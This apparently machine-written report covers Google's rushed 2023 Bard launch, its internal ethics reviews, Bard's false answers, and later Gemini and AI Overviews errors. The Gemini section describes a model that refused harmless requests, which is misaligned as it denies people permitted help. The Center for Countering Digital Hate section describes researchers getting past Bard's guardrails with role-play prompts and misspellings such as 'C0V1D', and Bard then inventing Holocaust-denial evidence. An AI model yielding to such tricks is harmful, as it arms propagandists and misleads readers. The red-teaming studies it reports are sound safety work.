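# Google's 2023 launch of Bard over internal safety objections

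## Why Google held its chatbots back, and what ChatGPT changed (2020 to January 2023)

Google released its chatbot Bard in answer to ChatGPT, made by its much smaller rival OpenAI. Google announced Bard in February 2023 and opened it to some users on 21 March, although one employee who tested it had called it "a pathological liar" and two company reviewers had recommended against the launch. Current and former staff say Google pushed its ethical commitments aside to keep up with a competitor. Google says it ran a limited experiment, with safeguards, after senior leaders had weighed the risks.

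Most of the public evidence comes from two April 2023 reports that draw on internal documents and on employees who mostly stayed anonymous. They are *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, which Communications Today reprinted from The New York Times, and *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, which Insurance Journal reprinted from Bloomberg. Both describe how Google moved slowly on chatbots for years and then hurried.

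### Why a chatbot states falsehoods

A chatbot like Bard runs on a large language model, a program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. The software picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Engineers train the model on huge amounts of writing, much of it from the web. During training, the model predicts a word from the words before it, and software compares the prediction with the actual word and uses the error to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions.

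Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research for years, explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why a language model gets facts wrong. He said that training mixes trillions of words together in the model's parameters, so the result is "a bit squishy" and the model sometimes gives the wrong date for something. A wrong date fits the grammar of a sentence as well as the right one does, and nothing in the word-by-word procedure checks the sentence against the world. A false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact is usually called a hallucination. In December 2022, Dean told Google's staff that a chatbot unsure of its answer might say that elephants lay the largest eggs, an example repeated in 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023*.

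"Liar" is a figure of speech when applied to Bard. A liar knows the truth and says something else to mislead. Bard produced both its true and false sentences by predicting words, so we needn't assume it meant to mislead anyone. The insult does convey a practical problem, since users can't tell from an answer's tone whether to believe it.

Developers try to reduce these errors after the first round of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers then train the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said in January 2023 that OpenAI had been collecting such ratings from a crowd of users for two years, and that its habit of releasing models to the public had given it a real advantage (*Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, The Philadelphia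 Inquirer, reprinted from The Washington Post). "Guardrails" is the wider term for the training, filters and rules meant to stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers, though none of them guarantees that an answer is true.

### Meena and LaMDA

Google had working chatbots well before ChatGPT. It announced one called Meena in 2020, and Dean told Patel that employees stuck at home during the pandemic liked to chat with it over lunch. Google never released Meena to the public because it considered the chatbot too risky, three people with knowledge of the process told the Times, according to the copy of the article in Communications Today.

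LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) followed in May 2021. In August 2022 Google let outsiders try it through an app called AI Test Kitchen, but only in what Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* called structured scenarios, with no open-ended conversation. By the end of that year LaMDA had gone through eleven separate ethics reviews, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*. Most people who had heard of LaMDA knew it because a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had claimed that it was sentient. Lemoine also told The Washington Post that Google had planned a full public release for the end of 2022. If he was right, and there is only his word for it, ChatGPT sped up a launch that was coming anyway.

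### The reasons Google gave

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On 5 December James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, was still urging care at a conference. Robison (2022), *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*, covered the conference under a headline that included the phrase "extraordinary range of risks and challenges". At a Google staff meeting that month, one popular question from employees was whether the company had missed an opportunity, "considering we've had Lamda for a while". Dean replied that Google ran much more "reputational risk" than a start-up if it gave people wrong information, and so was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said the company had to be "bold and responsible". CNBC first reported the meeting, and Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It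 Moves Too Fast* preserves a long extract of the story.

Pichai emphasized different reasons in an April 2026 interview with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He said the version of LaMDA he had seen was "a lot more toxic", and that Google had no complete version that had been through RLHF. "We couldn't have possibly put it out at that time," he said. He added that Google, used to measuring the quality of its search results, may have held a new product to a higher standard.

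Dean gave his fullest account in his February 2025 conversation with Patel. Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026) picked up the remarks in August 2026, the same month that SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reported his departure from the company. Dean said that Google had looked at chatbots as a search company would. He said search ought to be right every time, and these models "were not near that bar" and might also say offensive things. But he conceded that Google had also made a misjudgement unrelated to safety, by not appreciating how useful a chatbot could be for tasks people don't use a search engine for, such as drafting a note to the vet or summarising a text.

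Other people suspected a commercial motive. Advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue in 2021, Grant and Metz wrote in The New York Times in December 2022, and a user who gets a complete answer has less reason to click on an ad. Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's Ethical AI research team, told the Post that the company had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. In August 2026 the engineer Thibault Sottiaux, who had worked on an internal chatbot called LMChat, wrote that it was practically ChatGPT a year early. He said that Google was too nervous to release it and that its DeepMind laboratory was not allowed to launch products that might disrupt Google's business. *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！* (Jay, 2026) relayed his posts. Sottiaux now works for OpenAI, and Pichai and Dean work for Google, so none of them is a neutral witness.

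These explanations are compatible. "Reputational risk" is partly a safety reason and partly a business one, since Google's name suffers when its product harms or misleads someone. The difference matters for what came next because a standard for release based on the model's defects should change only when the model improves, while one based on harm to the business can change suddenly if a competitor makes waiting more harmful.

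### The review system before Bard

On paper, Google had an elaborate procedure for deciding such things. It published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon drone contract and the public objected to Duplex, a system that phoned restaurants without disclosing that it was a machine. The principles set seven objectives, including that AI should be "built and tested for safety", and ruled out four kinds of application. One was technology likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google promised to proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risk. In December 2018 the company added the formal review structure described in Nextgov's *Google Created a 'Responsible Innovation Team'* (2018).

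Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* describes the company's review structure. Product teams had their own privacy and trust-and-safety specialists. The central Responsible Innovation group, which Jen Gennai later led, sat above them, along with separate committees for areas such as health and cloud computing. Hard cases went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives. In 2019 a cloud committee turned down products for judging creditworthiness because the data and technology then available could produce unequal results by race and gender. It reaffirmed the decision a year later. In 2021 the council considered large language models. It let research continue "cautiously" and ruled that Google should launch no such model without a full AI Principles review.

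That ruling required a review but did not specify that a model had to pass it. Google's descriptions differ on how much power the reviewers had. In an undated summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, they decide whether to pursue an application at all, while in the 2022 update they provide "launch guidance", which might mean approval, approval with recommendations or a substantial rework. The ambiguity arose again in March 2023, when Gennai said that Bard's reviewers were not supposed to judge whether the launch should go ahead.

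Many other projects could skip ethics review. Two employees told Bloomberg, in a story reprinted by Insurance Journal, that reviews of products and features were "almost entirely voluntary". Reviews by Gennai's group were required only for research papers, Google Cloud's deals and products, and sensitive areas such as biometrics, identity features and children. This account fits Google's 2021 statement that it "encouraged" employees to engage with the process. An anonymous former employee quoted in Fox Business' *Former Google employee* went further and said that nobody assigned reviews by any consistent method, but that is one person's description.

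Rivals' products already influenced Google's decisions before ChatGPT. When Google tested its image generators Parti and Imagen internally, reviewers at first blocked all pictures of people. Staff complained, especially because other companies' models allowed them, so researchers looked for a safe way to loosen the rule. They generated 20,000 synthetic faces, checked that an existing classifier could catch the photorealistic ones, and then allowed images of people whose faces weren't photorealistic. Testing the change first seems a reasonable way to respond to competition. According to the 2022 update, Google still kept Imagen from the public.

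### The disputes over research

The compulsory review of research papers caused the worst trouble. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team, a research group separate from Gennai's reviewers. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models, such as repeating the prejudices of the web text they were trained on. According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, a vice president, Megan Kacholia, demanded that Gebru retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru refused, set conditions and wrote that if Google couldn't meet them she would find a suitable last day. In December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, which she says she never offered.

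Dean defended the decision, saying that the paper ignored relevant work on reducing bias and that the authors had not submitted it for approval in time. Several researchers replied that Google did not enforce the deadline evenly. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021 after accusing her of breaking its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account.

That same month Google put its responsible-AI teams under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. Fortune (2021) called this a move to stabilise the teams after months of chaos. Croak pledged to double the size of the AI ethics team, but it is hard to establish whether Google did so. Its 2021 update mentions a team "growing to 200 experts", but that team combined dozens of existing ones, so the figure doesn't show how many people were new. One former employee told Bloomberg that managers routinely discouraged work on fairness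 and that such work counted against the employee in a performance review. In January 2023 Google laid off at least three members of the responsible-AI team, including its head of governance and programmes.

El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a part-time Google researcher and university professor, had a similar dispute with the company. He used mathematical theorems in a paper to argue that the largest models are more vulnerable to attack and carry unusual privacy risks. According to the Times report in Communications Today, Google refused in January 2022 to let him publish it, reviewers asked for substantial changes, and he released it through the École Polytechnique instead. Bloomberg gives a milder account and dates the paper to late 2022. It reports that Google questioned his use of the company's name and that he volunteered to drop it. Both report that he left in early 2023 unhappy with how Google treated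 such work, and he told the Times that "research censorship" was part of the reason.

As a result, Google researchers had to pass a review to publish a warning about language models, while teams building ordinary AI features often did not need one.

### The code red

ChatGPT changed Google's priorities within weeks. In December 2022 management declared a "code red", an emergency response to the threat to Google's search business. Grant and Metz reported that management moved people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments onto new AI products. The review council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut. By January 2023 Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year, according to a slide presentation seen by the Times and described in its story, which Deccan Herald republished.

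The presentation also described a fast track called the "Green Lane," which would push the staff who check AI for fairness and ethics to approve projects more quickly. Teams developing AI would find ways to conduct their own reviews, and the company would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. For a chatbot in search, Google still listed accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation as priorities. For other products, it aimed to reduce hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. Google planned to loosen its standards even though an internal analysis in the same slides found that its tools for spotting hateful, sexual or violent content performed worse than OpenAI reported for its own.

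At a meeting of the review council, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told executives that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI and asked them to fast-track projects. Gennai attended and later described the meeting to her staff, in a recording that the Times reviewed. She recalled Walker saying, "This is the company priority", and then, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She also said some of the executives answered that they would maintain safety standards.

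Some people inside Google did not regret the change. One former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, engineers could struggle to get access to Google's most advanced models and often experimented with other companies' models instead. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who had worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes" in the new urgency.

That December Gennai called a meeting of the Responsible Innovation group and suggested that faster releases might require some compromises. Google scores its products in several categories to measure their readiness for public release. In some, such as child safety, a product still had to reach 100%. In other categories the company might not have time for perfection, and Gennai doubted that a product had to reach 99% for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. "We might be at 80, 85 percent, or something," she said,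 according to the Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal.

Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the scores. The governance chapter of Google's 2022 update defines risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency, but it contains no such percentages. If 85% means that 85 of every 100 test questions drew an acceptable answer, a product with millions of users would give many unacceptable answers every day. If it means that a team had finished 85% of a checklist, the number gives little idea of how often the product would treat anyone unfairly. It is also unknown whether 99% had been the earlier requirement, whether Gennai's suggestion became a rule, or what Bard scored.

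## What followed at Google: Bard's errors, later launches and changes to review (April 2023 to 2026)

In March 2023 two reviewers from Gennai's group recommended against launching Bard because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai took the recommendation out of the reviewers' document, according to the copy of the article in Communications Today. Gennai told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. Outside groups began testing it within weeks, and their results support the reviewers' claim of inaccuracy. The danger is harder to judge because the testers counted bad answers but did not track how people used them.

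### Did the warnings prove right?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online hate and misinformation, published one of the first tests of Bard in early April. Its researchers drew up 100 false narratives on nine themes, including vaccines, climate change and antisemitism. They spent up to 15 minutes on each, trying prompts that might lead Bard to promote it, and then recorded one prompt and its answer. The center's *Misinformation on Bard, Google’s new AI chat* reports that 78 answers failed because they contained false content without a disclaimer. Another 18 promoted the narrative but then added some correction, and the other four passed.

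Those numbers measure how Bard's guardrails held up against people trying to get past them, so an ordinary user would have seen far fewer falsehoods than 78 in 100. When the researchers asked simple questions about the same narratives, Bard usually declined or disagreed. It failed when they asked it to play a character, or when they misspelled a keyword, writing "C0V1D" for Covid. Bard produced misinformation on all ten climate narratives but on only five of the ten about vaccines.

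A speech written for a fictional character isn't a hallucination either, since the user has asked for something false. But Bard also invented evidence that a propagandist could copy straight into a post. In a 227-word monologue denying the Holocaust, it claimed that a photograph of a starving girl in a concentration camp showed a paid actress. A Google spokesperson told Prakash for *With the right prompts Google's Bard can easily jump its guardrails* (2023) that the company would act against hateful or dangerous content and that its policies forbade using Bard to misinform. The company also said that such a new product could sometimes give "inaccurate or inappropriate" results.

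OpenAI's models also produced misinformation when asked, and in one company's tests they did so more often than Bard. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, gave Bard 100 simply worded requests for content about false stories already circulating online. Bard wrote misleading essays on 76 of them, according to The Star's *Google’s Bard writes convincingly about known conspiracy theories* (2023). In similar NewsGuard tests, GPT-3.5 had repeated about 80 of 100 false stories and the newer GPT-4 all 100, according to 9to5Google. In August 2023, NewsGuard tested both companies' chatbots on a random sample of 100 false claims. Brewster and Sadeghi (2023), in *Red-Teaming Finds OpenAI’s ChatGPT and Google’s Bard Still Spread Misinformation*, concluded that neither had improved in six months.

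Bard did worse on ordinary factual questions. In *Microsoft Bing outperforms five other generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, Morreel, Verhoeven and Mathysen (2024) gave six chatbots 95 multiple-choice questions from the University of Antwerp's medical licensing exam in June 2023. The questions were not available online, so the models could not have seen them in training. The researchers also marked which of the chatbots' explanations for their answers contained faulty reasoning or contradicted current medical literature.

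Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) gave the chatbots a harder task in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*. They provided the study-selection criteria from 11 published reviews of research on the shoulder's rotator cuff and asked for matching trials. They classed a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong.

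| Test | What the researchers counted | Bard | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brewster and Sadeghi, August 2023 | False claims repeated | 80% | Not tested | 98% |
| Morreel and colleagues, June 2023 | Correct exam answers | 61% | 67% | 76% |
| Morreel and colleagues, June 2023 | Answers with a hallucination | 22% | 15% | 7% |
| Chelli and colleagues, July 2023 versions | Hallucinated references | 91% | 40% | 29% |

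Bard's worst result was on references. Of the 104 it supplied, 95 were hallucinated and none matched a study in the original reviews. It often gave several versions of the same imaginary paper with slightly different titles. The exam results were much closer. Bard matched the average student, and with only 95 questions, its gap from GPT-3.5 could be chance, though its gap from GPT-4 probably wasn't.

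Of these tests, the exam comes closest to the reviewers' concern about danger, because 20 of its questions included an option that would endanger the patient. Bard never chose such an option and the other five chatbots chose one each, a difference too small to call Bard safer. Bard initially declined to answer 13 questions, but the researchers found that asking it to regenerate its draft produced answers to nine of them. Two of those answers were wrong.

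Other medical comparisons differ on which company's chatbot was more accurate. *Systematic Review on Large Language Models in Orthopaedic Surgery* describes one study in which Bard beat ChatGPT on standardised questions, by 58% to 47%, and another in which it lost by 50% to 69%. So the staff who complained about Bard's false statements had identified a real fault, but one that Google's competitors shared to varying degrees. The medical exam and reference studies tested Bard after Google had moved it from LaMDA to a newer model, PaLM 2, so they don't show exactly how bad the March version was.

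### Google's fixes

Google first worked on Bard's arithmetic. A model that predicts likely words may produce a plausible number without calculating it, so in June 2023 Google gave Bard a method called implicit code execution. When a question seemed to need calculation, Bard wrote a short program, ran it in the background and used the result in its answer. Krawczyk and Subramanya (2023) reported in *Bard is getting better at logic and reasoning* that this improved accuracy on computation-based word and maths problems by about 30% in Google's internal tests.

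Krawczyk and Subramanya gave no starting score and did not say whether the 30% improvement was relative or in percentage points. If Bard had previously solved 50 problems in 100, a relative gain of 30% would take it to 65, while a gain of 30 percentage points would take it to 80. Either would be useful. But running code does not prevent made-up references or false accounts of people's lives, and Krawczyk and Subramanya warned that Bard "won't always get it right" even on calculations.

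The September update dealt with factual claims more directly. Users could press a "Google it" button to have Bard look for web pages that supported or contradicted its answer and highlight the statements it could check. Pinsky (2023) also announced further reinforcement learning in *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* and said that Bard's answers were now more accurate, without giving a figure. The button helped users who already doubted an answer, but those who believed a false one had no reason to press it.

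Pinsky still called Bard "an experiment", but the same update let users connect it to Gmail, Google Docs and Drive, and extended existing features to more than 40 languages. Google was expanding Bard's reach while improving it, so a lower error rate would not necessarily have meant fewer errors in total.

### The break-up of the review team

Jen Gennai helped write the AI Principles in 2017 and founded the Responsible Innovation group the next year, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. In January 2024 she suddenly left her post as its leader. Sara Tangdall, another influential member, left the group the same month. Google divided the remaining staff, keeping about 10% in place and moving 90% to trust and safety, according to BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*.

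The group carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including Bard's, according to OODA Loop's summary of a WIRED report on the restructuring. A Google spokesperson said the group's work would continue in a stronger form but wouldn't give details. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* says the changes left employees questioning whether Google could keep its promise to develop AI responsibly.

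The transfer placed reviewers among trust and safety staff, who deal with abuse of Google's products. The reviewers might have gained more influence over launches than a small ethics group had, but they might also have lost the time and standing to ask whether a product should exist at all. The count of 500 reviews doesn't show which happened, because it leaves out how many products the reviewers changed, delayed or stopped. Google also didn't explain who would now make the final decision if a reviewer objected to a launch, the question that Bard had raised.

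### Gemini's pictures and AI Overviews

On 8 February 2024 Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini, after its newest family of models. It also began selling a more capable version for $20 a month. Google said it had tested the new products extensively for safety and built them to follow its AI Principles, according to *Google banishes Bard chatbot for AI rebrand as Gemini* (Liedtke, 2024).

Two weeks later Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Users who asked for historical figures, such as German soldiers of the Second World War, had received pictures of people whose ethnicity did not fit the setting. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president whose organisation included Search, wrote in a company blog post that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious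 than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

This was nearly the reverse of the complaint about Bard, because the failure came from Google's attempt to correct a known bias in image generators. The precautions Google had taken with Imagen's pictures of people would not have helped, since checking that faces look realistic doesn't show whether a soldier is historically plausible.

AI Overviews, the short answers that a language model writes and Google places above its ordinary search results, failed in a way closer to Bard's. Soon after Google released them to all American users in May 2024, people found overviews that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. Liz Reid, the head of Search, wrote that there was sometimes little serious material on odd questions, and that some of the advice came from satire or from jokes on internet forums. Google restricted its use of such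 pages. Reid also said that AI Overviews generally didn't make things up the way other language-model products might, and that errors usually came from misreading a question or a web page.

Reid said Google had tested the feature extensively before releasing it, including with people deliberately trying to make it fail. Neither Reid nor Raghavan said whether a reviewer had warned of the faults that appeared, so we can't count these incidents as two more cases of managers overruling a warning, as they did with Bard. Testers may instead have failed to try the questions that users asked on the first day.

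The feature kept spreading despite the errors, and by October 2024 it served hundreds of millions of people. Google's *The AI opportunity* called it a "groundbreaking advancement" and announced that Raghavan would become chief technologist and Nick Fox would take over Search. In little over a year, a chatbot introduced as a limited experiment had led Google to put machine-written answers at the top of its main product.

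Later tests did not suggest that the industry had solved the problem. NewsGuard found in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that ten leading AI tools together repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. That figure is an average, so Gemini's own rate could have been better or worse. On AI Overviews specifically, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a recent study which found that they regularly gave incorrect information and included facts their cited sources did not support.

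### The German rulings

That fault affected a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary. In January 2026, a Google search for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an AI Overview that began with "yes". It then described subscription traps and unexpected bills for services such as business listings, which the publisher supposedly justified by citing phone calls that had never happened. The overview had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies, and the first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

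The publisher's lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had brought up much the same text.

On 28 May the Regional Court of Munich I granted most of the publisher's requests in an interim injunction that threatens Google with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's information. German law is lenient with search engines for that reason. An operator can't be expected to check the whole web, so it normally has to act only once someone points out an obvious violation of the law.

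LG München I (2026) held that this protection does not cover AI Overviews. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and, above all, made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It added that Google alone controls the algorithms and can compare an overview with the pages behind it, and that people don't need the feature to use the internet. The finding about unsupported claims is hard to reconcile with Reid's 2024 assurance that AI Overviews generally don't make things up.

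Google's lawyers also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges answered that a false statement doesn't become lawful because a reader could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply that rule to newspaper headlines, which many people read without reading the article. The judges added that if everyone had to check every link, the overview would lose much of its use. The same objection applies to Bard's "Google it" button.

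The ruling is narrower than some headlines implied. The judges left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher in this case had complained twice. Google planned to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). It said publicly that overviews can occasionally miss context, like ordinary search results, and repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, called the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability highly unusual.

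A second German court adopted that theory in September in a case about AI Mode, the part of Google's search that writes longer answers. A doctor and former professor learned from a colleague that AI Mode had attributed another former professor's criminal conviction, suspension and several employment lawsuits to him. He wrote to Google the same day to explain the mix-up. Google told him it would take no action, and still refused after receiving a lawyer's letter.

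*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the Regional Court of Aachen banned the statements on 24 September, less than four weeks after the doctor first heard of them. This order is also provisional. The judges wrote that Google could easily have checked the claim by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, and would have found that the statements were false.

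## Does competition weaken safety review? The debate from 2023 to 2026

The German courts dealt with false statements after Google had published them. Internal review is meant to catch such faults before release, and since Bard's launch people have disagreed about how well it works when a company is trying to catch up with a competitor.

### Critics, Google and the people who welcomed the pressure

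Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager who is president of the Signal Foundation, told Bloomberg that ethics would not work unless it took "precedence over profit and growth", according to the copy of the article in Insurance Journal. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired in 2021, said that even if Google never ordered anyone to stop ethical work, people who felt unsupported would "probably do less good work because of it". Ethics staff also told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile. If they were right, review can fail because reviewers stop objecting, even when no manager overrules them.

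Google denied that it had to choose between speed and care, and Pichai called its approach "bold and responsible". According to Communications Today, the company told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of internal debates. On this view, a small release is a precaution, because some faults appear only when outsiders use a product, and a company that starts with few users can fix them before they reach many. Some employees also thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

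Other employees gave Bloomberg a less flattering reason for the "experiment" label. They said Google's leaders had decided that the public might forgive the shortcomings of products called experiments. Both reasons could be true. But a limited release protects people only while it stays limited, and by September 2023 Google was connecting Bard to users' email.

Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager who saw benefits in the code red, wanted to know whether Google could "challenge OpenAI at their own game". Some of his former colleagues believed that early release would improve the technology faster, through feedback. In May 2026, Smith asked Nick Fox, who runs Google's search business, whether Google should have abandoned caution sooner (*Google’s Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*, 2026). Fox said that would not have been right. He was surprised that ChatGPT had won people over despite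 being slow and inaccurate, but he thought Google's reputation for accuracy had "served us well" since.

Fox was defending Google's wait before ChatGPT, so his answer doesn't show whether the company moved too fast afterwards. He also gave it on stage at an event for Google's advertisers, after a quarter in which revenue reached $110 billion, and caution was easier to praise once Google had caught up.

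### How rushing can become the better choice

An invented example with two companies shows how competition could push both into a launch that neither would choose alone. Each company chooses to be careful or to rush, and its points represent how well it does.

| What the companies do | No penalty for rushing | Any company that rushes loses 2 | Only a company that rushes alone loses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
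| Both are careful | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One rushes | 4 for the one that rushes, 1 for the other | 2 for the one that rushes, 1 for the other | 2 for the one that rushes, 1 for the other |
| Both rush | 2 each | 0 each | 2 each |

Without a penalty, a company always does better by rushing. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival rushes. So both companies rush and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. If rushing also damages a company's reputation enough to lose it 2 points, being careful becomes the better choice, by 3 to 2 if the rival is careful and by 1 to 0 if the rival rushes.

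The penalty has to exceed 1 point to have that effect, so rushing becomes the better choice again if the penalty falls below that. Google had believed that its name made the penalty large. ChatGPT's popularity suggested that many people would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes, and Google encouraged them to expect some by calling Bard an experiment. Smith concluded from Fox's remarks that Google, because of its brand, had needed a competitor to go first and get consumers used to less reliable information. That resembles the table's last column, where a company is penalized for rushing alone but not for following a rival. In that column, the best choice depends on what the rival does, and Google's rival had already launched by December 2022.

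*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more general model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity", e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

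If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety slightly makes a team slightly more likely to win, but also slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With n teams, these effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), or at full safety if µ/(en) is 1 or more. When µ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which means an 80% chance. If two teams mind losing only half as much, they take no risk.

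In this example, the race is more dangerous when the teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the formulas give a two-thirds chance of disaster whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. Google certainly learned something about a rival from ChatGPT, but the comparison is limited because the model has one winner and only one kind of failure, a catastrophic one. Bard's false answers did not end the race or wipe out everything Google could gain from it.

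In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, allowed that an AI race might have no finish line. They called responsible development a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. They listed five things that make companies more likely to be careful: trust that others will be careful, larger gains when everyone is, smaller losses for a company that is careful when others aren't, smaller gains for one that rushes when others don't, and worse results when everyone rushes.

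Trust can't make care the better choice in the table's no-penalty column, since rushing scores 1 point more whatever the rival does. In the last column, the better choice depends on trust, because care has the higher expected score whenever a company thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful.

Askell and colleagues assumed that going first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they acknowledged research that found late entrants often do better. To see how bad things could get, they also assumed that companies care only about profit, which they did not find plausible. They noted that modeling a single round makes the problem look harder than it is, because companies that meet repeatedly can build trust or retaliate.

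### Microsoft and Bing

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, using OpenAI's technology, about six weeks before Google launched Bard. According to the Times report in Communications Today, Microsoft ethicists and other employees had raised concerns about the technology ten months before Google's reviewers objected to Bard. They warned in several documents that it could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and damage the factual foundation of modern society.

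Those warnings date from about May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT. Over the summer, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October Microsoft moved most members of Ethics and Society, one of its largest technology ethics teams, into other groups. There was no popular rival chatbot yet, so one can't have caused any of this. Microsoft was trying to gain ground in a search market that Google dominated. In the example's terms, Microsoft was trying to get the 4, while Google that December was afraid of getting the 1.

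The team's few remaining members joined daily meetings with the Bing group. After the launch, they recorded concerns that users might depend on the chatbot too much, believe its wrong answers, or mistake it for a human because it used emojis and called itself "I". Microsoft laid them off in mid-March 2023.

Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in an email that month that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about "things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company with a product "is the long-term winner just because they got started first". He sent the email after Bing's launch, so it can illustrate only one executive's attitude and cannot explain the rush, although people often cite it as an explanation.

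His prediction looked right for a while. In October 2023 Microsoft reported 29% growth in its cloud business, helped by demand for AI, and Alphabet's shares fell by more than 6% after Google's cloud grew more slowly than analysts had expected. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race*, thought the aggressive approach was working but warned against reading much into one quarter. By 2026 Google had recovered, so a head start of a few weeks had not decided the contest. But Google had hurried, so its recovery doesn't prove that it could have waited longer.

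Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. She said experts from across the company had worked on Bing and key people had access to the training data. Three people involved in the work said ethics experts could not get answers about what data OpenAI had used. Both accounts can be accurate if the "key people" were not the ethics experts. The number of ethics staff also does not measure their influence, and five current and former employees said Microsoft did not consistently enforce its own guidelines.

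### What ethics staff describe

Staff at other technology companies made similar complaints. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom worked on responsible AI. One of the paper's four authors worked at Google Research. The interviewees mostly found product teams friendly, but few had the authority to require a change. A former ethics worker named in the study as Morgan said no vice president wanted to defend a team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when a serious objection would mean delay.

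Engineers asked what score counted as fair enough ("Is it 80%? 85%?"), according to one participant, and the staff often had no clear answer. Gennai gave her group the same two figures for what might be enough for a launch. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that staff relied on in place of formal power, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee left his job partly because he expected to become the whistle-blower, without protection, if something went wrong near a launch.

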